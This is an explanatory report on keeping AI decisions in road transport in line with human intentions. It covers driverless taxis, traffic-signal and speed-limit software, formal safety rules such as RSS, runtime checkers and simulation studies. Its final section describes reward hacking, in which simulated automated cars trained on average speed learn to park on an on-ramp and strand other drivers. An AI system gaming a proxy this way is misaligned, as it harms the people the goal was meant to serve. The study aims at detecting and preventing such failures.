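# Keeping AI decisions in road transport within human intentions

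## What AI decides in transport, and whose intentions count

Artificial intelligence (AI) now makes decisions in road transport that drivers, traffic engineers and taxi dispatchers used to make. It drives cars with nobody at the wheel, adjusts traffic lights and the speed limits on electronic motorway signs, and matches passengers with drivers and sets their fares. Engineers wrote some of this software as explicit rules. Much of the rest learns from data, and even its makers cannot tell from the code what it will do on a given street. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the effort to make such systems act as people intend. Alignment is awkward in transport because many people use the same road at the same time and intend different things.

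### Three decisions

Suppose a driverless taxi has to turn left at a junction, across oncoming traffic. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all its driving within stated conditions. Waymo, the driverless-taxi arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, describes the work of its own ADS in four steps. First, the car locates itself by matching its sensor data to a detailed map of kerbs, crosswalks and stop signs, which the company makes before any car starts work in a district. Second, software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by timing laser pulses) to identify the cyclist on the right, the oncoming van and the colour of the light. Third, the software predicts many paths that the cyclist and the van might each take. Fourth, it plans a path and a speed for the taxi, and the steering and brakes carry them out. Much of the difficulty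 of a left turn is in the prediction, because whether the gap ahead of the van is wide enough depends on what the van's driver is about to do, which sensors can't measure.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two models that process the scene side by side. The fast one fuses the sensor data and helps the car respond quickly when, for example, something appears from behind a parked car. It breaks the scene into individual objects, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains. The slower one, trained with the help of Google's general-purpose model Gemini, takes in the scene as a whole. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, this model can prompt the car to turn round even if the next lane is physically clear. A separate layer of onboard software checks any resulting path.

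Decisions in a traffic control centre are usually smaller. Boston's transportation department began using Google's Project Green Light in 2024. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* reports that the software infers a junction's current signal sequence from anonymised phone movements, then looks for changes that would cut delay. It typically proposes moving a few seconds from one phase to another or changing the offset between two neighbouring lights. The City of Boston's *Project Green Light* page explains that engineers at the traffic management centre review the proposal and make the change. Vancouver has also kept control of its signals. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) reports that Google gets no connection to them.

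Other systems put their decisions into effect without an engineer reviewing them first. *Trustworthy AI for Intelligent Traffic Systems (ITS)*, a white paper by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS and Huawei's research centre in Munich, describes a design in which cameras at each junction film the traffic, neural networks identify and track the vehicles, and forecasting software computes new signal plans for many junctions at once. An older controller at each junction still prevents conflicting directions from getting green at the same time. On Interstate 24 near Nashville, 67 learned controllers along 17 miles set speed limits that change with the traffic. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who built the system and evaluated its performance on the road, count about 35 million decisions in six months, or roughly one every thirty seconds for each controller. That is too many for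 people to approve individually, so fixed rules called safety guards override the controllers when a constraint requires it.

When a passenger requests a car, a ride-hailing platform's software estimates how long each nearby driver would take to reach the pick-up and offers the trip to one of them. Platforms often hold requests for a few seconds and match them in a batch to shorten the total wait, so the nearest driver does not always get the job. The driver has a short time to accept or decline. The fare depends on expected distance and time, and usually rises when many people nearby want rides and few drivers are free. The passenger's price and the driver's pay need not move together. None of these decisions count as driving in the usual technical vocabulary, which comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It excludes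 trip scheduling and the choice of destination from the driving task, so a car could perform that task perfectly on a trip that somebody objects to.

### Whose intentions

The passenger wants to get there quickly and step out at the door. The operator, the company that runs the fleet or the platform, wants paying trips and no crashes. Cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers want to get past safely and without being blocked. The road authority looks after the whole network. The legislature has written its intentions into traffic law, which requires, for instance, that drivers stop for a school bus that is letting children off. Driverless cars have sometimes broken that law. Workers are affected too. The pricing formula determines the pay of the platform's drivers, and bus drivers need their stops clear.

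These wishes conflict at the kerb. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports, using data from the city's transport agency, that Waymo's cars in San Francisco collected 4,178 parking tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026. The weekly average rose from about 80 in 2025 to about 145 in 2026. Waymo's Bay Area fleet also grew from more than 800 cars to more than 1,200 within about a year, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that each car parks worse. The largest group, 2,038 tickets, was for stopping in stands reserved for buses and other specific vehicles, according to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026). Others were for double parking and blocking bike lanes. Cars received 577 of the tickets at one address near Fisherman's Wharf.

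Waymo told The Washington Times (2025) that its cars take the safest option and that most of these violations follow a drop-off. A car will typically pull into a restricted zone when the alternative is a busy road or a spot far from the passenger's destination. If that is right, many of these tickets don't result from a malfunction. The car serves the passenger and the operator, while cyclists have to swerve round it. Waymo pays an average of about $115 a ticket, but Electrek quotes the safety researcher Phil Koopman as saying that "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo". The city can also specify what it wants in a form that software can follow. For Market Street, the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Announces Next Phase of Waymo Operations on Market Street* sets out up to seven specific places for pick-up and drop-off, at designated hours.

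Nobody has a general formula for settling such conflicts. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper for the US Department of Transportation, assigns responsibility for vehicles to the companies and agencies that run them, and responsibility for roads and signals to policymakers, who must weigh safety against efficiency and cost. Fraunhofer IKS lists about a dozen groups with a stake in a traffic system, from emergency services to insurers, and accepts that some will inevitably lose out when software optimises for the whole city. Strangely, the list does not mention workers by name.

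### From intention to street

A person's intention passes through several steps before it affects what a car does. Somebody, often somebody else, turns it into a specification, the written or coded statement of what the system should do. Training or programming then produces a policy, the rule that turns what the system observes into an action. The car's behaviour results from applying that policy in real traffic. Every step can lose part of the intention. Fraunhofer IKS uses the term "semantic gap" for the loss at the first step, which occurs because people's expectations are often implicit and engineers struggle to write them out as a complete set of requirements. For example, "Don't obstruct traffic" leaves unclear whether a car may stop for half a minute while a passenger gets out with a suitcase. The institute advises showing the people affected how the system behaves, revising the requirements,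 and repeating the process.

One common way to get from a specification to a policy is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The policy picks an action, usually in a simulator. The simulator computes what happens next, and a formula called the reward function turns the result into a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to a higher total reward more likely, and the cycle repeats, perhaps millions of times. The total is normally a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

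Suppose a traffic light loses one point per second for every waiting car. With γ at 0.99, a car waiting a minute from now counts a little over half as much as a car waiting now. Training will push the policy towards short queues of cars but not towards green lights for pedestrians, because pedestrians do not appear in the formula, however obvious it was to the engineers that they matter too. The number of waiting cars is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. A policy can score well on a proxy while doing something nobody wanted, like the simulated car that blocks an on-ramp to keep traffic on the main road moving fast.

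In practice, the reward function is seldom the whole specification. Waymo trains its ADS partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with rewards and penalties for its actions. It also uses a separate model, called the Critic, to judge the quality of the driving, and adds the onboard checking layer. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that was trained in a traffic simulator and then used directly on Interstate 24. The researchers block invalid choices before the policy can pick them, and use the safety guards to keep posted limits within constraints from the traffic management centre and the state's transportation department.

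Four things can go wrong along the way:

1. Somebody stated the goal wrongly, so that a system which meets its specification still does what people did not want. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, describes a video of twenty-three Waymo cars stuck behind a van in San Francisco, apparently because they would not cross a double solid line to get round it.
2. The system learned something other than the stated goal. A speed-limit controller that trained only on weekday traffic might learn to lower the limit at five o'clock instead of when a queue forms, the kind of undesired relationship that Vasudevan, Townsend and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Intelligent Transportation Systems (ITS)*, warn can come from carelessly prepared data.
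3. The system misread the scene. Waymo (2020) gives the example of hundreds of shop mannequins on the pavements of Los Angeles's Fashion District, which software could mistake for pedestrians who want to cross.
4. The supervising human failed, as when a driver switches on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, and stops watching the road.

Each kind of failure needs a different repair (rewriting the rule, changing the training, improving perception or redesigning the human's job), but outsiders often cannot tell which kind occurred. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, describes a video of a Waymo car trying to get round California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280. The video is consistent with three explanations: the software may not have recognised the patrol cars as a roadblock, it may have recognised them but had no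 instruction about roadblocks, or training on ordinary traffic may have taught it to overtake slow vehicles.

### Who is supposed to be watching

Whether a human supervises the driving depends on the level of automation. SAE International defines six levels. Its 2021 wording, published jointly with ISO as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, is current but under review.

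| Level | Name | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns or intervenes for a moment at most | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises throughout |
| 3 | Conditional | Does all the driving in set conditions | Stays ready to take over on request |
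| 4 | High | Does all the driving in set conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop | Nothing; may be a passenger, or absent |
| 5 | Full | As Level 4, but wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

The "set conditions", called the operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds and times of day the makers designed the system for. They can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

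Level 2 and Level 4 cars both steer and brake by themselves, so they may look the same from the pavement, but they differ in who has to catch the mistakes. At Level 2 the system can fail to respond to something in the road and still be working as designed, because the design relies on a driver who notices and brakes. A driver who looks away is still the driver, and is neglecting the job. At Level 4 anyone in the driver's seat is a passenger and may sleep. Level 3 is in between. The human need not watch the road but must respond to a takeover request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after making one. Yu and colleagues point out that when humans and automation share control, the hazards of both remain and their interaction creates new ones, although they add that the total risk is not necessarily higher.

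When a Level 4 car cannot continue its trip, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on what has failed, the car may leave the motorway lanes first or stop in its current path. A car stopped in its path can meet the definition and still delay a fire engine, so even the fallback serves some people's intentions better than others'. People can still be involved at this level. If a car stops before a large object, it can request remote assistance, and a person who sees through its cameras that the object is an empty bag can tell it to proceed, though the car still does the driving.

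SAE deliberately wrote the levels as descriptions of roles. A buyer or regulator can therefore learn from a Level 4 label who should be doing what, but not how well the system performs its role.

### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

Each kind of evidence can only partly show whether an automated vehicle will do what people intend on the road. A mathematical proof can establish that software obeys a written rule, but the rule may be the wrong one. According to *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), such proofs are not yet possible for complex learned systems, because their behaviour depends on the data they meet in training and in use. Simulation lets engineers test dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk, but simulators differ from real streets, and the paper concludes that validation in real traffic is indispensable.

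Evidence from real traffic is also incomplete. Waymo reports a more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, which almost everybody wants. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found lower risks, but also disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Crash counts leave out late ambulances and the 8,309 parking tickets. Surveys can record what cyclists and passengers would have wanted at the kerb, but not what the car does there.

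## Formal proofs: driving rules written as mathematics

A proof can cover situations that test drivers would hardly ever meet. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. They guess that the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and testing would have to start again whenever an engineer changed a line of the planning software. The three instead propose writing careful driving as a set of formulas and proving that a car which obeys them never causes a crash. They call the result Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS.

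### The safe gap

RSS doesn't promise that the car will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the drivers around it swerve into it, and the only sure way to avoid that is to stay parked. The aim is therefore that the car should never be the cause. RSS starts from five rules that any driving instructor would recognise:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
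2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way when somebody fails to give it.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

Most of the work lies in turning such sentences into quantities. For the first rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the worst case that they consider reasonable. The front car brakes hard without warning. The rear car is accelerating at that moment, keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes to a stop. The smallest safe gap d between the two is

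d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B))

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's. ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. It then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

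Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, the rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s², and the front car may brake at 8 m/s². Before it brakes, the rear car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is about 43 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the safe gap is about 24 metres.

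The proof that this gap is enough uses induction. It divides the trip into stretches and shows that if the car begins one stretch safely, it will begin the next one safely too. The situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. RSS forbids a stationary car from setting off in a dangerous situation, so every trip begins safely. If the situation never becomes dangerous after that, there is no crash, because the gap cannot shrink to zero without first falling below d. If it does become dangerous, the car must immediately make what RSS calls the proper response, which means keeping its acceleration to a or less for the time ρ and then braking at b or harder. The gap was d when the situation became dangerous, which is by definition enough for this manoeuvre. Either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops and waits until it is safe to set off. In both cases the next stretch begins safely,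 and the argument repeats until the trip ends.

The reasoning is similar with several lanes. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so a car has to respond only in the direction that became unsafe last. It can also work out its duty to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit. This would fail if RSS also required a car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, because the car ahead of it might be braking at the same time. On a road whose lanes all run alongside each other, no cars collide if they all make the proper response. So if two cars collide, at least one of them has broken a rule, or an assumption was false.

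The proof also makes an easily overlooked assumption, that the rear car's braking b is weaker than the front car's B. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that the formula can fail when the rear car brakes harder. The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision that happens before then. If the rear car in the example brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4, the formula gives a safe gap of zero, although the rear car needs about 2.4 metres. The paper adds the missing case. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) is more rigorous. It proves the following-distance rule in KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step of the proof, and provides code to which the proof carries over.

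### Choosing the numbers

The theorem holds for both the 43-metre gap and the 24-metre gap, so it gives an engineer no basis for choosing between them. If cars are five metres long, a full lane at that speed carries about 1,500 cars an hour with the longer gap and about 2,500 with the shorter one. The gap also depends on B. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it would need 68 metres in the first example. Choosing these values requires a judgement about how much caution is practical on a road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and want regulators to set them.

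The nearest thing to an agreed list of such assumptions is IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), a survey, reports that the project originally planned a formal mathematical model of how a vehicle should decide. The published standard instead sets out a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users can reasonably be expected to move, which the safety model inside an automated vehicle must take into account. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves refinement to regulators and manufacturers, and does not settle how the assumptions should change with the vehicle's operational design domain. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives numerical limits for four traffic scenarios from recorded traffic, each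 tied to a measured rate of occurrence. Because these limits describe what drivers usually do, some driver will eventually exceed them.

IEEE 2846 fills a gap between two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448 with hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that IEEE 2846 covers only what the vehicle may expect of other road users, but a cyclist also needs to know what to expect of the vehicle.

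Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, point out that the standard also has no procedure for testing conformity, does not prescribe how the vehicle itself should behave, and does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles are safe with each other. They use a toy example to show why that guarantee is hard to provide. Each vehicle is a point on a plane, and two points are safe together if they are at most one metre apart. A regulator publishes one reference point and approves every point within a metre of it. Two approved points can then be unsafe together, because they can lie on opposite sides of the reference, two metres apart. Adding reference points makes the entry test stricter, but more of the points that pass are then guaranteed to be safe with all the others. Similarly, cars from two companies could each pass a test against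 a standard human driver and still be unsafe when they meet.

### A solid line and a stopped van

RSS deals with collisions. A car must also stay in its lane, keep its distance from parked vehicles and get its passenger to their destination, and sometimes it can't do all of these. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used on the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy. A rule here is a function that gives each possible course of events a score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance and a higher score means a worse violation. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority.

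Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane, beside a solid line, and nothing is coming the other way. The car can wait behind the van, which violates a rule against being blocked. It can squeeze past within the lane, which violates a rule about clearance, or cross the line to leave plenty of room, which violates a rule about keeping to the lane. The planner compares the options on the highest-ranking rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie. If the rule against being blocked ranks first, waiting is the worst choice. The car then crosses the line if clearance ranks second, or squeezes past if lane keeping does. Censi and colleagues ran both rankings in their planner, with a stationary vehicle in the road, and it produced these two paths. If clearance and lane keeping both outrank the rule against being blocked, the car may wait for as long as the van stays there. The twenty-three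 Waymo cars in Herger's video behaved as if their rules were ranked this way, though the video can't show how Waymo's software works.

The priority order need not be complete. A regulator could require that avoiding a collision outranks staying in the lane and leave the ranking of clearance against lane keeping to the manufacturer. Censi and colleagues prove that the manufacturer can then fill in a missing priority, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any preference the regulator has fixed. The proof is unusual because it is about the specification. It lets a regulator write the rules that matter to everybody and a manufacturer write the rest.

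How far the method scales is less certain. NuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules for a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, arranged in about a dozen priority groups. The only part of the ranking they thought was beyond dispute was that human safety comes first.

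### Traffic law in temporal logic

Many traffic rules concern what must be true throughout a manoeuvre, or what must happen before it ends. Temporal logic, a notation for such rules, adds operators for time to the usual "and", "not" and "if … then". The operator G before a statement means that the statement holds at every moment considered, and F means that it holds at some moment. "The car comes to a stop and stays stopped" becomes FG(standstill), which means that from some moment on, the car is always standing still.

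Section 4(1) of Germany's road traffic regulations requires drivers to keep a distance that is generally large enough for them to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, write the rule as

G(precedes → keeps_safe_distance)

At every moment, if another vehicle is in front of the car, the car keeps a safe distance from it. Each term needs a definition that a computer can evaluate. "Safe distance" becomes a formula much like that of RSS, but without the term for acceleration during the response time, and somebody must again choose the braking values. Translation also changes the law a little, because G ("at every moment") does not on its own allow the exceptions that the word "generally" does, so an engineer has to add them one by one. For simplicity, Lin and colleagues leave out the details for vehicles cutting in.

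### Checking a learned planner while it drives

Proofs about whole learned planners are still out of reach, but it is much easier to check each decision against such formulas just before the car carries it out. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the simplest arrangement. A complicated planner drives as long as the RSS gap is safe. When the gap becomes too small, a switch hands control to a simple controller that only makes the proper response, then returns control to the planner once the gap is comfortably safe. The proof only has to cover the switch and the simple controller. Safety guards on motorway speed limits use the same idea.

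SanDRA, a system that Lin and colleagues built at the Technical University of Munich, applies this to a general-purpose language model, which few people would trust to plan a car's driving unsupervised. The software describes the traffic in words, and the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o in most tests, replies with a ranked list of three manoeuvres, such as "accelerate, move to the right lane". The software turns each manoeuvre into a temporal-logic formula and joins it to the formulas for the traffic rules. It then computes the reachable set, which contains all the positions and speeds the car could reach while obeying the combined formula and staying clear of other vehicles. If the set becomes empty before the planning period ends, the car cannot carry out the manoeuvre safely and lawfully, and the software tries the next one. If all three fail, the car carries out an emergency plan that the software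 has kept ready.

In one test, the car approached a German junction at 7.7 metres per second and had been told to drive faster. The language model's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane, but the reachable set was empty after 2.4 seconds because the vehicle ahead filled all the space. The second choice also led to a collision. The third, to slow down and stay in lane, was safe, but it failed when Lin and colleagues added the traffic rules. The car was already too close to the vehicle ahead and could restore the legal distance only by braking abruptly, which another rule forbids without good reason. The emergency plan then stopped the car.

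Lin and colleagues then compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model planner without a formal check, on simulated motorways. They tested three levels of traffic, with ten starting situations for each level and three runs of up to 30 steps for each situation. The SanDRA results in the table come from the version that allows for every movement other vehicles could make within its assumptions. The ranges cover the three levels of traffic.

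| Planner | Runs without a crash | Average steps (of 30) with no crash and no broken rule | Average distance in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | 8–12 | 95–117 m |
| SanDRA, checking for collisions only | 100% | 13–17 | 86–114 m |
| SanDRA, checking for collisions and traffic rules | 100% | 20–21 | 70–86 m |

The check prevented every crash, but the car still broke at least one of three rules in about a third of the steps, partly because most runs began with the cars too close together. Enforcing the rules also made the car travel about a fifth less distance, and it was braking in emergency mode about a quarter of the time. The check took 0.03 seconds on average. GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to answer, far too long for a car in traffic, and a smaller model on a local computer took 0.7 seconds.

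Two other experiments found similarly large effects. Ma and Yu (2023), in *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving*, added a layer that detects and corrects violations as they arise, and the share of compliant driving rose from 13.85% to 84.46%. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, added a filter to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The filter gives each trip a risk budget, measured by how close the car comes to others, and divides what is left by the number of steps remaining. It blocks any action that would exceed this share, and the limit tightens in dense traffic. Across four simulated driving tasks, the average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. However, the theorem behind the filter assumes that a sufficiently safe alternative exists at every step. On a real road there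 is sometimes none, so the guarantee doesn't cover the situations where it would be most useful.

### Getting language models to translate the law

Experts have written most of the existing formulas by hand, which is slow, and legislatures keep changing the law. Language models could do some of this work. The 2025 review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* describes an early attempt, TR2MTL. It used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to translate German rules and parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into a temporal logic that can also express time limits.

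Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, studied twenty rules that German courts have derived from the solid white line. These rules matter for the stopped van. Under one of them, a driver may not cross the line to overtake a vehicle waiting to turn left, so a car would need to determine why the van has stopped. Zin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to translate the rules into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and people then checked the results. Their new method had the model identify who may or may not do what, then describe the scene left implicit in the rule, and then write the code. The model got 15 of the 20 rules right. With nineteen worked examples but without these steps, it got 12 right from ordinary English and 11 from a more regimented English.

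GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and a stronger model may well do better, but some of the problems come from the law and from Prolog. When a rule referred to a safe distance, GPT-4.1 often wrote a condition called "safe_distance" without giving it a value, which was reasonable because the law contains none. Prolog has no built-in way to express time, so "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a plain prohibition.

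Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, worked on a larger scale, with 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law. Their main difficulty was finding which provisions apply. Without help, the language model Qwen3-8B tended to match a provision that mentions traffic lights to junctions and crosswalks even when the text mentions neither. After they trained it to use a catalogue of 227 road features and conditions, its score for matching laws to situations rose to 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.51 for the best alternative method. They then had the model derive what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of conditions, and compared its wording with requirements that people had written. It scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, about twice the scores of the best alternatives. These two scores measure shared words, so they are only a rough guide to how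 often the model got the law right.

Jian and colleagues installed their checker in 20 automated vehicles from research institutions at a national competition in China. The vehicles drove on real roads among virtual traffic, through 15 scenarios. Seventeen of the twenty crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, pedestrians or others with priority. Experts confirmed the violations, which the checker had detected without any information about the vehicles' inner workings. The scenarios were designed to provoke violations, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary driving.

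### Objections and replies

All these guarantees depend on measurements. RSS needs the distance to the car in front, its speed, and the braking power of both cars. Koopman and colleagues list reasons the braking figures can be wrong: worn or wet brakes, cold tyres, a downhill slope, a bend that uses up some of the tyres' grip, and better brakes fitted to the car ahead. If the rear car in the earlier example brakes at only 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 6, it needs a gap of 43 metres but has only 24. Assuming the worst conditions everywhere would restore the proof, but few people would buy a car that always drove as if on an icy hill.

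Their reply is to divide driving conditions into many small sets, such as a dry, flat road, each with its own limits and its own proof. The uncertainty is then whether the car has recognised which set it is in. For errors in detecting objects, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent sensing systems for each object, and calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing. This estimate depends on the systems failing independently, and heavy rain may well affect several sensors at once. Both replies are sensible engineering, but they replace part of the proof with an estimate.

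A lawyer might object that words like "reasonable" are vague on purpose, so that courts can apply them to cases nobody foresaw. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that RSS is only one interpretation of the duty to take reasonable care. They argue that a car must act on some interpretation, and that the public can at least inspect and dispute a numerical one. This seems right, provided people don't treat the numbers as the law itself.

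Strict obedience can also obstruct traffic, as SanDRA's shorter distances suggest. Human drivers often break the rules. Lin and colleagues left the traffic rules out of one test on recorded city traffic because so many of the drivers had broken them. Their paper mentions relaxing the rules as one way to reduce the emergency braking, and Jian and colleagues want future systems to allow justified exceptions. A rulebook can allow exceptions openly, because its ranking shows which rules take priority. Someone must still decide that crossing a solid line is better than blocking a street, and a road authority may disagree with the carmaker.

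The most serious worry is that a car can be free of blame and still do avoidable harm. Censi and colleagues tested this by giving their planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down and would hit the other vehicle more gently. When collisions that were the car's own fault counted as worse, it stayed in its lane, where the crash would be harder but the other vehicle was on the wrong side of the road.

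RSS's fifth rule gives a partial answer. If another driver fails to respond properly and the car can escape, it must do so. But the escape must not breach the car's duties to anyone else, and the car plans it on the assumption that the other driver carries on as before. In the experiment, the swerve would have breached such a duty. It is a moral question whether a gentler crash that is the car's fault is better than a harder one that isn't. Censi and colleagues wanted national or global regulations to set such priorities after a public debate, rather than leaving them to engineers.

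## Simulation experiments: wrong goals and the step from simulator to street

Whoever sets such priorities will want to see how a car acts on them before it drives among people, and a simulator is the cheapest place to test this. Researchers can run the same junction thousands of times. They can also deliberately train a policy on a slightly wrong goal and measure it against the right one, which is nearly impossible on a street.

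### The cars that never merge

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied a simulated motorway where a few automated cars drive among a larger number of human drivers, and more traffic arrives from an on-ramp. The true goal is short commutes for everyone, but the training formula rewards high average speed, which sounds much the same. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) report in *Correlated Proxies* that the automated cars stop on the ramp and stay there, so the motorway traffic flows freely and the drivers stuck behind them never finish their commutes.

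An example with 25 cars and invented speeds shows why. If an automated car blocks the ramp, 20 cars on the motorway drive at 30 metres per second and the other 5 stand still, so the average speed is 24 metres per second. If it merges, the traffic has to make room and all 25 cars drive at 22. The formula therefore scores blocking higher. Over a three-kilometre stretch, however, merging gets all 25 cars through in 136 seconds, while blocking gets 20 through in 100 seconds and the other 5 never arrive. Better training would not help, because the car would only learn to block the ramp more reliably.

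Most people would call this reward hacking, but it is surprisingly hard to say exactly what the term covers. Nearly every reward function differs from the true goal somewhere, and a formula that has nothing to do with the goal was never a proxy in the first place. Laidlaw and colleagues settle both points by comparison with a base policy, which in the traffic experiment is a common model of how people drive. They record the situations and actions that the base policy produces, score each one with the proxy and with the true goal, and compute the ordinary correlation between the two scores:

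r = average of [(P − mean P)/s_P × (T − mean T)/s_T]

P is the proxy score, T is the true score, and s_P and s_T are their standard deviations. If r is above zero, the formula counts as a proxy. Reward hacking then means that a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy.

By this definition, average speed is a reasonable proxy, because faster traffic goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally. But people hardly ever park permanently on a ramp, so the correlation gives no information about what happens when someone does. Training then moves the policy towards just such situations, where nobody had checked whether a higher average speed still means shorter commutes.

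One weakness of the definition is that it depends on the base policy. Almost any policy would pass if it were compared with a very bad driver. The definition also takes the true goal as given, though a researcher also chose that goal, total commute time. A policy that shortened the total by making the same five drivers wait every morning would not count as hacking.

### Staying close to ordinary driving

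If the trouble lies in unfamiliar situations, one remedy is to make them expensive. Laidlaw and colleagues train the policy to maximise

(average proxy reward) − λ√χ², where λ = s_P√(1 − r²)

The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. Each combination of situation and action has a ratio, which is its share of time under the new policy divided by its share under the base policy. χ² is the average of this ratio over everything the new policy does, minus 1. It is zero when the two policies behave identically.

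To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that a car is either stopped on a ramp or doing something else, and that policies differ only in how they divide time between the two. Ordinary drivers spend 1% of their time stopped on the ramp. The χ² is about 0.01 for a policy that spends 2% of its time there and about 24 for one that spends half its time there. With a correlation of r = 0.6 between the proxy and the goal, the penalty is 0.08 standard deviations of the proxy for the first policy and 3.9 for the second. Average speed would have to rise a great deal to offset the penalty for blocking the ramp, while waiting slightly longer to merge incurs almost no penalty. The penalty also shrinks as r approaches 1, because a proxy that tracks the goal closely needs less supervision.

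Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the gain in proxy reward divided by s_P is greater than √((1 − r²)χ²), the policy has also improved on the true goal, even though nobody measured that goal. This condition is sufficient, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy meets it. The theorem also gives no useful bound for a policy that enters situations the base policy never meets, because the ratio there is infinite.

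In the traffic simulator, the base policy scored −2.28 on the true goal (in thousands, where closer to zero is better). Training on average speed alone gave −57.38, about 25 times worse, while adding the penalty gave −1.15. A policy trained directly on the true goal scored −0.93, so the penalised policy achieved more than four fifths of that improvement over the base policy, despite training on the wrong formula. All scores are medians over five training runs.

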